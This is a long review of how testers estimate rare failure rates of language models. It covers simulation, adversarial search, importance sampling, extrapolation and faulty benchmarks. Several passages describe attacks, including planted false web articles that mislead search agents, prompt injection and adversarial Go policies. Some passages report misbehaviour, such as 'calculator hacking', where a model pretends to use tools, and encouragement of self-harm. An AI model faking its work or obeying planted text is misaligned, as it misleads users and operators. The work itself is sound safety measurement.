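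Long conversations occur in ordinary use, but testers find them harder to reproduce. Deployment simulation can include them because it keeps the earlier part of a real conversation and replaces only the last reply. It may therefore miss errors that build on each other when the new model writes every reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in a row and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They used ChatGPT conversations, so the result may not hold for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that each depend on earlier ones.

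#### Many inputs with one cause

Calculator hacking is a failure with a single cause and many triggers. Simulation with recent conversations would have exposed it in GPT-5.1 before the release. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 did it at a similar rate when it continued WildChat conversations, which took place at least a year before the model existed. The earlier models in those conversations had not done it. The behavior therefore came from GPT-5.1 and did not depend on anything peculiar to recent ChatGPT conversations. A tester who found one case by chance would have been right to expect many more.

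A tester cannot tell from one strange answer whether it comes from a general habit or from an odd combination of words that nobody will ever type again. To find out, the tester can change everything in the input except the suspected cause and see whether the failure persists. If a model pretends to search when asked to calculate a restaurant tip, the tester might try a mortgage payment, a cricket average and a recipe for six people. Failures on all of these would suggest a large T. If the failure disappears when one word changes, T is probably small.

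A general cause may carry over to new conversations but still produce failures at a different rate when the tools around the model change. Simulation underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking 21-fold. That behaviour depends on how the model uses a tool, and the researchers' copy of the live system was apparently not close enough.

#### Very large numbers of uses

If a service handles 100 million turns a day, a failure that occurs once in a million turns will happen about 100 times a day. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of seeing it.

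Williams and colleagues' grader found unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. At 100 million replies a day, that would be 3,700 unsafe replies daily. An operator could hardly ignore that many, even though few people would call a model unreliable for getting 0.0037% of its replies wrong. Wrong answers about coin flips at the same rate would matter far less, so the seriousness of the problem depends on both the number of failures and the harm each one does.

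Simulation also works worst for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, such a behaviour could occur almost 500 times a day and still be too rare for the method. A search can still show that such a failure exists, and an operator with enough traffic should then assume that some users will encounter it if they write anything like the input that triggered it. But a large N does not make the failure likely to occur in use if D(T) is practically zero, as it is for a thousand-character string of nonsense.

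OpenAI therefore presents simulation as an addition to adversarial testing and still uses both. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported results on Challenging Prompts and ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

#### Adversaries who choose the inputs

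Someone who profits from a model's errors can look for failures as a tester does and then exploit them. D(T) then depends on how much the attacker gains, how much access they have and how hard the attack is, so the trigger's frequency in past traffic predicts it poorly.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) studied an attack on AI agents that look up answers online. The researchers used a language model to create four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no agent could answer from memory. The agents could search these articles and read any number of them. In half of the runs, the researchers planted one false article at the top of the first search results and left everything else in place. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four independent articles gave it as $2.5 million. The planted article put it at $8.7 million, cited a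 non-existent review and dismissed the true figure as a common mistake.

This one article reduced GPT-5's accuracy over 587 questions from 65.1% to 18.2%. The accuracy of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 27.2% to 3.8%. Every agent had been told that some sources might contain fabrications, but the agents hardly searched more than usual when the sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and readings per question with the planted article and 6.5 without it. In some runs, it read several of the true articles and still gave the false answer.

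People who used the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, so the questions were answerable and ordinary checking was enough to resist the false article. The human test does not allow a precise comparison with the models because it covered only 50 questions from a single world, and Shah and Ozgur offer it only as a check that the task could be done. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 from August 2025, are now old, so the figures do not describe the best current agents.

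How often planted articles cause errors in ordinary use depends on who controls the search results. Suppose that one question in 1,000 brings up a planted article, spread evenly over all topics. If GPT-5 were otherwise as accurate as in the experiment, its overall error rate would rise unnoticeably, from 34.9% to about 34.95%. But a fraudster has no reason to spread false articles evenly. If one reaches the top of the results for a particular investment, GPT-5 might mislead about four in five of the people who ask about that investment. Shah and Ozgur point out that people can already influence search rankings by paying for placement and tailoring pages to the ranking system, so the attack requires no access to the model. They tested false articles only in the top position.

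An attacker can also try repeatedly, so a low failure rate is less reassuring against attacks than in ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, in which third-party text, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to take control of an agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from earlier ones may need fewer, but the operator may notice the attempts and block them.

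### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak opponent

The gap between ordinary performance and failures found by deliberate search is unusually large in the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

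The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best human players, even though it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Even when KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move, the adversary won 72% of games. The same strategy worked against several other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

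Losing to the adversary does not show that KataGo plays Go badly, just as beating professionals did not show that it was free of gross errors. A human amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. A player's wins against one chosen opponent are therefore very weak evidence of how it will do against others.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) examined three attempts to repair KataGo. In one, KataGo's developer had begun to include ring positions in the program's training, and the resulting version never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further, with 8% of the computation used to train the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also found a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot take one back because of a rule against repeating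 positions. This attack won 91% of games, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

The researchers also tried a more thorough repair, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at a superhuman setting, again by capturing a ring. The training had made KataGo harder to beat, since this attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched eight times as much. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 128 times as much. In case the original design was at fault, the researchers built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary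 that they had adapted to it.

The failures in Go clearly share a cause. Nearly all the successful attackers exploited rings of stones, across different programs and network designs. In the discussion below *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer explains why the shared cause did not make the problem easy to fix. Rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in how they connect to the rest of the board. The number of combinations is enormous, and what KataGo learns about one carries over poorly to the others. Frankl and colleagues' model, in which each repair removes a whole region of failures, is too optimistic here, because each round of training removed only part of the region and attackers then exploited another part.

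This trigger seems to arise by accident less often than typing errors do. KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself, and its developer says it learned so little about rings because they are rare in those games. Rings are apparently uncommon in ordinary human games too, although online players have come across some troublesome ones. The discovery therefore changes very little for someone who uses KataGo to review club games. Some accidental failures would occur over a large number of games, but Tseng and colleagues measured wins by trained attackers and did not estimate how often accidental failures occur.

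An opponent who knows the strategy can trigger the failure on purpose, and the Go case meets this condition more fully than the others. In a tournament with prize money, the attacker's 97% win rate could become KataGo's actual loss rate once its opponents had learned the strategy. Its record against opponents who hadn't learned it would not predict the result.

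## Can the results of a search be turned into an estimate of how often a failure will occur?

A targeted search can find failures far too rare for deployment simulation to measure, but it does not show how often they occur. To estimate that, testers have to account for both the variation in inputs and the randomness in the model's answers to any one input. In the weighted sum for the failure rate in use, D(x) describes the first and f(x) describes the second. A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so the same message can get 9,999 refusals and one set of harmful instructions.

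### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. This probability, written p from here on, is f(x) for a single type of failure.

A pass-or-fail test takes one answer per input and discards most of this information. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 different requests for instructions to make a poison, and it refuses them all. Every request might have an elicitation probability of one in a billion. But if 100 of the requests had a probability of 1 in 500 and the other 900 stayed at one in a billion, the testers would still see 1,000 refusals 82% of the time. Over 100,000 similar requests, the model would almost certainly never give the instructions in the first case, but would give them about 20 times in the second.

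Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small models with freely available weights 313 plainly harmful requests, with no wording designed to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests after that.

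Sampling on this scale took more than three million answers per model and still couldn't measure a probability of one in a million. To use elicitation probabilities, testers therefore need a way to measure small probabilities with little compute, and a way to extrapolate from the inputs they tried to the inputs users will send.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues mainly worked on predicting results for untested inputs from tested ones. Their method takes the elicitation probabilities of a small test set as given and forecasts the highest probabilities in a much larger set. It focuses on the highest because a few inputs often account for much of the risk.

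They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the shape known as the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is now the share of inputs that score above ψ, then for high scores

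log S(ψ) = aψ + b

which is a straight line. They choose a and b to fit the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to inputs rarer than any in the test, and convert the scores back into probabilities. Because the score contains two logarithms, the straight line has a simple meaning. Each time the number of inputs grows tenfold, −log p for the worst of them shrinks by the same factor.

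Suppose that the top 1% of inputs have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.000001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.0001. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the line continues as follows:

| Share of inputs | −log p | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
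| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

A test with 1,000 inputs would probably have produced no failures, but the worst of 100,000 inputs is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts. If the model answers each of the 100,000 inputs once, the same curve implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure. Most of that chance comes from inputs other than the very worst, because there are many more of them.

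Small measurement errors cause larger forecast errors the further the line extends. If the measured value for the top 0.1% had been 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the last forecast would be 0.006 instead of 0.017. The measured value depends on about one input in a test set of 1,000, which is why Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are sensitive to which inputs are in the test.

The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were that close 86%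 of the time.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of them were off by less than tenfold, the rest must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

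Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, such as a statement that two household products make chlorine gas. This takes little compute but leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The average error was only about 1.5-fold, perhaps because the probabilities were much higher and left less room for large errors. The method also gave fairly accurate forecasts for inputs that were not attacks, using 100,000 sets of developer instructions, some of which made a model more likely to choose a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question.

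All these forecasts assume that the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same distribution. In the poison experiments this was true by design, since the same model wrote both sets from the same prompt. The experiments therefore show that a short search can predict the results of a longer search of the same kind. The forecasts apply to ordinary users only if the test inputs are a fair sample of what those users send.

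The results of an adaptive search don't meet this condition. The program that Huang and colleagues built, for example, makes more and more of its attempts near earlier failures, so its ten worst inputs are not the ten worst of a thousand random inputs, and a line fitted to them would have no clear meaning. Real attackers adapt too, but Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt.

### Sampling from an altered model

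Before anyone can extrapolate, somebody has to measure the elicitation probabilities, and ordinary sampling takes far too many answers when failures are rare. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y and A(y) the probability that the altered model does. After k draws from the altered model, the estimate is

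p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(y)/A(y) over all failing answers

The ratio P(y)/A(y) is the answer's weight. If the altered model is 20,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/20,000, or 0.00005, of a failure. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 draws are failures and their average weight is 0.00005. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

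Angell and colleagues made their altered models by steering. They recorded a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote its answer. Stronger steering produces more failures, but they look less like the original model's failures. The researchers therefore blended the steered model's predictions with the original's, or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

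Their estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it did not directly check their smallest estimates, such as a probability of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and the second model's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

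#### The effect of rewording

Importance sampling in this form accounts for randomness in the answers to one fixed input. It doesn't account for differences in how users word a request, which can matter greatly. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was for how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". The second wording was the most harmful of 25 rewrites, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical change, but none of the rewrites was meant as an attack.

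Angell and colleagues estimated the risk over many inputs by combining their measurements with a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to estimate what share of inputs exceeds a given elicitation probability, and the estimate reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But the test was fairly easy, because they split the requests at random and rewrites of the same question would usually have appeared in both parts.

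#### Failures that the altered model misses

The correction works only for failures that the altered model produces often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original model in the earlier example also gives the dangerous instructions inside a short story in 9 out of 100,000 answers. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. The altered model readily gives plain instructions but writes such a story only once in ten million answers. A sample of 1,000 will almost never contain one, so the testers will again estimate 1 in 100,000, which is now ten times too low.

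Statisticians would still call this estimate unbiased, because its average over infinitely many repetitions is correct. About once in 10,000 repetitions, the sample would contain a story, whose weight of 900 would raise the estimate to 90%. These overestimates would balance all the low estimates. But testers who run the procedure once will almost certainly get a low estimate, with no sign that it is wrong. If the altered model can never write the story, even the long-run average is too low.

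Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. It gets worse with longer answers because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 130.

Yang and colleagues train the altered model by adjusting the original model's weights to make the failure more likely, and they penalise it for moving too far from the original. The penalty becomes stronger when a few answers start to dominate the estimate. The method can start without any examples of the failure, which helps when failures are too rare to collect.

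The researchers checked the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the easiest setting to verify, for events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training was counted. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of 16 of the correct probability. That is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million. Because checking the estimates took so much sampling, the researchers used only GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters.

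Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, used another extrapolation instead of the weights. They blended the predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse, and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. As the original model's share rose in equal steps, the compliance rate fell by a roughly constant factor, for example from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. They extended this trend to estimate the rate for the original model alone. The method could distinguish requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never do, using up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. This result shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its estimated rates are accurate.

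A comment on the post describes how the estimate could be too low. Suppose a model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, while the altered copy often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". The trend would then reflect only the rarer insult, and the estimate would be one-eleventh of the true rate of insults.

Another approach, in Liu, Didier and colleagues' *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), uses the original model instead of an altered one. The model writes many answers at once, and a program regularly shifts computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. This removes the mismatch between two models, but the method could still do badly on failures that give no sign until the last few words.

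#### How faithful the altered models are

Measuring how much altered models miss requires a large collection of the original model's rare failures. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, made one by sampling a billion answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with 50 million to each of 20 prompts from real users. They labelled the answers for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

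For each task, a method must supply an altered model that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers. Xun and colleagues then use two scores to compare its failures with the original model's. The first is high if the altered model rarely produces failures that the original does produce, as with the short stories. The second is high if the altered model often produces failures that the original would be very unlikely to produce. Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and is zero when the distributions match.

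No method both required little computation and produced failures like the original model's. Special instructions and steering required little computation, but their results stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. In one task, the behaviour was swearing and the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means. The original model's example was a mostly ordinary definition that contained a swear word, whereas a steered model produced a swear word among strings of broken letters. The steered model's output is practically useless for estimating how often the original model swears.

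Training the model on its own genuine failures worked better, but it needed about a million uses to match the methods that required less computation. The failures came from ordinary sampling, so finding each example of a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 took about 100,000 answers. Importance sampling is meant to avoid generating that many answers. The more elaborate training methods that Xun and colleagues took from earlier research were no better overall.

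These results are compatible with the good agreement that Angell and colleagues found. Harmful compliance may be unusually easy to bring about by steering, since earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. In *PosteriorBench*, how well steering worked depended more on the type of behaviour than on how rare it was. Blending an altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, improved every method that Xun and colleagues tried it with. Altered models that matched the original more closely also gave more accurate probability estimates.

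The low-compute methods also gave poor estimates on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. On the small model, every method did worse on encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body, two behaviours that required a language model to recognise. Neither was especially rare, at 2 to 9 in 10,000 answers, but the answers were longer, which gave differences between the models more room to build up.

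### When the input is random

Researchers can also apply importance sampling to the choice of inputs, which comes close to turning a search for failing inputs directly into a failure rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often small models produce one particular token on inputs drawn from formally specified distributions. The models always choose their most likely next token, so each input either produces the target token or does not.

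Their search favours inputs that trigger the token, so they weight each one it finds by D(x)/S(x), its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the search. As in the weighted sum, S(x) is the share of attempts that the search spends on x. The weighting removes the distortion that makes the failure rate in a search differ from the failure rate in use.

This method requires knowing D(x) for every input the search finds. Wu and Hilton knew it because they had defined the distribution themselves, but nobody can state the exact probability that a user will type a given paragraph. S(x) is also unknown for many searches, such as those that depend on human testers' hunches.

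Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which doesn't use a search. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then uses it to calculate how often the target token would score highest. One version splits the activations from each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial cases. Importance sampling was more accurate overall.

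Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this verdict depends on how one scores the errors. They reused Wu and Hilton's eight input distributions, with true probabilities measured on about four billion random inputs each, and focused on tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no input that triggered them and so gave an estimate of exactly zero, which could mislead a safety tester into thinking that a failure nobody found cannot happen.

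Two common measures of error become infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting the estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which real testers do not have. Parulekar and Liu instead define the penalty for estimating p when the true probability is q as

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. The rule is proper, meaning that an honest best estimate minimises the expected penalty. When ε is negligible and α is 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty. When α is 2, the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times as large.

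Changing α, which sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates, reversed the order of the two leading methods. One was the version of activation extrapolation that recombines halves, which tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. The other was Parulekar and Liu's own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one in ten of the cases that reach each step get past it, five steps give a probability of 1 in 100,000. With equal penalties, their method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the recombining method did better because most of its errors were overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards might reasonably prefer it, even though its estimates are less accurate.

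### Lower bounds from realistic prompts

If a search can miss whole kinds of failure, its results are better suited to showing that a failure rate is at least a certain value. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has developed such a measure, called the propensity bound. *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a stated description. Transluce trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out the described behaviour, and used the bound to guide their search. The agents found, among other things, ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

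The prompts have to be realistic because many searches produce gibberish that no user would write. A related paper, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), describes a model trained to write prompts that would elicit a given response, with a penalty for prompts to which a language model assigned a low probability. Ideally, the trained model would write each prompt as often as that prompt occurs among the natural prompts that lead to the response.

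The logic of such a bound is similar to that of importance sampling. Let R(x) be the probability of prompt x under a reference distribution of realistic prompts, and S(x) its probability under the search. The failure rate F over the reference distribution then satisfies

log F ≥ the average, over prompts from the search, of log f(x) + log R(x) − log S(x)

This holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Suppose the agents have found that a model fails on one in ten prompts about rituals for sealing a friendship, whatever the exact wording. Such prompts make up one in a million under R, and the agents write them in the same relative proportions as under R. Then R(x)/S(x) is 0.000001 for each of them, and F is at least 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in ten million. Other prompts may cause the same failure, but they can only make F larger. If the agents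 miss a kind of failure, the bound is less informative but still holds, whereas the same omission would invalidate an importance-sampling estimate.

The bound also discourages agents from finding one strange prompt and repeating it, because S(x) would be large while R(x) stayed tiny, making the bound close to zero. Xun and colleagues found the same idea useful for answers to a fixed prompt. Their best way to choose between altered models was to estimate the logarithm of the behaviour's probability minus the mismatch between the altered model's failures and the original's. The mismatch cannot be negative, so this quantity is also a lower bound, in this case on the logarithm of the probability.

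A propensity bound applies only to R, which usually comes from a language model's approximation of what people write, so it does not bound the failure rate in use. If real users hardly ever ask about friendship rituals, that rate could be lower than the bound. The judge that decides what counts as a failure must also be accurate, since a search tends to find the judge's mistakes. In Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues' *WeirdChat* (2026), a catalogue from Transluce, an early version of the judge treated advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm.

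*WeirdChat* contains more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour that automated searches found in six open-weight models. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers then sampled many more answers to estimate how often each pattern occurs. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of answers and others in nearly all of them. These rates are estimates of f for those prompts.

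Anthropic gives similar frequency estimates for scenarios from its own automated searches, but advises readers to treat them with caution because the searches were aimed at failures and the scenarios often contain details that suit the models used to develop them. If another model fails less often in the same scenario, it may be more reliable, or the search may not have found the version of the scenario that affects it most.

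Each of these cases lacks D(T), the share of real messages that belong to the group T on which the failure occurs. This share is almost impossible to measure for a single prompt, which may never recur word for word, but easier to measure for a broad category. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for categories of user requests that lead a model to violate its developer's description of how it should behave. They look for categories general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to cause the failure reliably. An operator could then sample real traffic and count the messages that fit. If the category made up 1 in 10,000 messages and the model failed on 3% of a random sample of messages in that category, the category would account for about three failures per million messages. The 3% has to come from that sample of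 real messages, because the model would probably fail more often on the examples that led the search to the category.

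## How can one tell whether the model or the test is at fault?

Most tests produce a few artifact failures, which are caused by errors in the test rather than by the model. Any estimate of the failure rate includes them. A search for failures collects them, because a question with a wrong answer key registers as a failure just as a question that the model cannot answer does.

### How filtering concentrates errors

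Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. A model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, so it passes 873 and fails 97. It also appears to fail the 30, since a right answer is marked wrong and a wrong answer will rarely match the key's mistake. If testers keep only the failures, they are left with 127 questions, 30 of which have wrong keys. The share of bad questions has risen from 3% to 24%.

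If e is the share of wrongly keyed questions in the original test and a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, the share of bad questions after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

The share rises steeply as models improve, because a better model fails fewer sound questions and just as many bad ones:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Bad questions kept | Share of bad questions |
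|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | about 76% |

The formula slightly overstates the problem. Some wrong answer keys repeat a popular misconception, so a model that repeats it too will pass. If that happened with 10 of the 30 bad questions, bad questions would make up 17% of those left after filtering instead of 24%.

Requiring repeated failures raises the share of bad questions among those kept. If the model had an independent 10% chance of failing each sound question on each attempt, it would fail only one in 100,000 sound questions five times in a row. A tester who required five failures would then keep all 30 bad questions and practically no sound ones. Real failures cluster on hard questions, so the true share of bad questions would be between 24% and 100%. About two-fifths of the apparent failures were doubtful in each of the searches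 that misled DeepSeek R1 and BERT, which is consistent with that range.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of expert knowledge whose organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. Writers made about 70,000 attempts. The models got some 13,000 of these wrong, which then went to human reviewers, and the finished test has 2,500 questions. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key, and the models were marked wrong on all of those, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or about 16%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share of wrong keys and a writer could try the same question more than once, but it suggests how many errors the reviewers had to catch. They did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

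FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the chemistry and biology questions when it tried its agent on them. It then had experts check the answers using its tools. According to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only answers in these subjects. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published accounts of the noble gases found on Earth. A model with accurate knowledge of chemistry is quite likely to fail this question. FutureHouse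 blamed the requirement that questions defeat the models, which it said led writers to use trick questions that confused the writers and reviewers too.

In a September 2025 revision of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Most of the gap between that 18% and FutureHouse's 29% seems to come from the rule for counting a question as bad. Phan and colleagues' figure rose from 18% to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method. The remaining four points are only just outside FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two groups checked slightly different sets of questions.

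Phan and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that experts disagree about as often on other tests of this difficulty, and that doctors often disagree about complicated cases. This is a reasonable defence of the question writers, but a question on which competent experts disagree still cannot show that a model is wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrections affected only the worked explanation, which is not scored, and "uncertain" means that the reviewers could not settle the matter, so these figures do not show that 73% of the test was wrong.

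The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many questions had faults that mattered. On text-only questions whose wording or answer the reviewers changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. On the whole text-only test, it rose from 33% to 43%. These increases are consistent if the changed questions make up about 26% of the test, and the other six models' scores imply 24% to 29%. This estimate covers every subject, whereas FutureHouse checked only two, so the similarity to its 29% may be partly a coincidence. The estimate may also be somewhat high, because Zhai and colleagues used several models' answers as evidence when looking for faulty questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but this method may still have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

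One correction to the answer key concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because rounding differences in the hardware occasionally make the two runs disagree, and it was changed to exactly 1. An engineer might well prefer the original, since the right answer depends on whether the question is about the algorithm or a real machine.

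Correcting the wrong answer keys raised each of the seven models' scores on the whole test by 8 to 12 points but didn't change their ranking. The models still got roughly half of the corrected questions wrong, so finding a fault in a question doesn't show that the model could have answered it.

### Graders that reject correct answers

Even when the answer key is right, a test can mark a correct answer wrong if the grader fails to recognise it. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined whether such grading errors explain the common finding that language models are very sensitive to wording. They gave seven models questions from six test sets, using 12 templates for each. A template is the text around the question, such as an instruction to choose a letter or a number. They graded the answers by the usual automatic methods and then again with another language model, which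 judged whether each answer meant the same as the official one.

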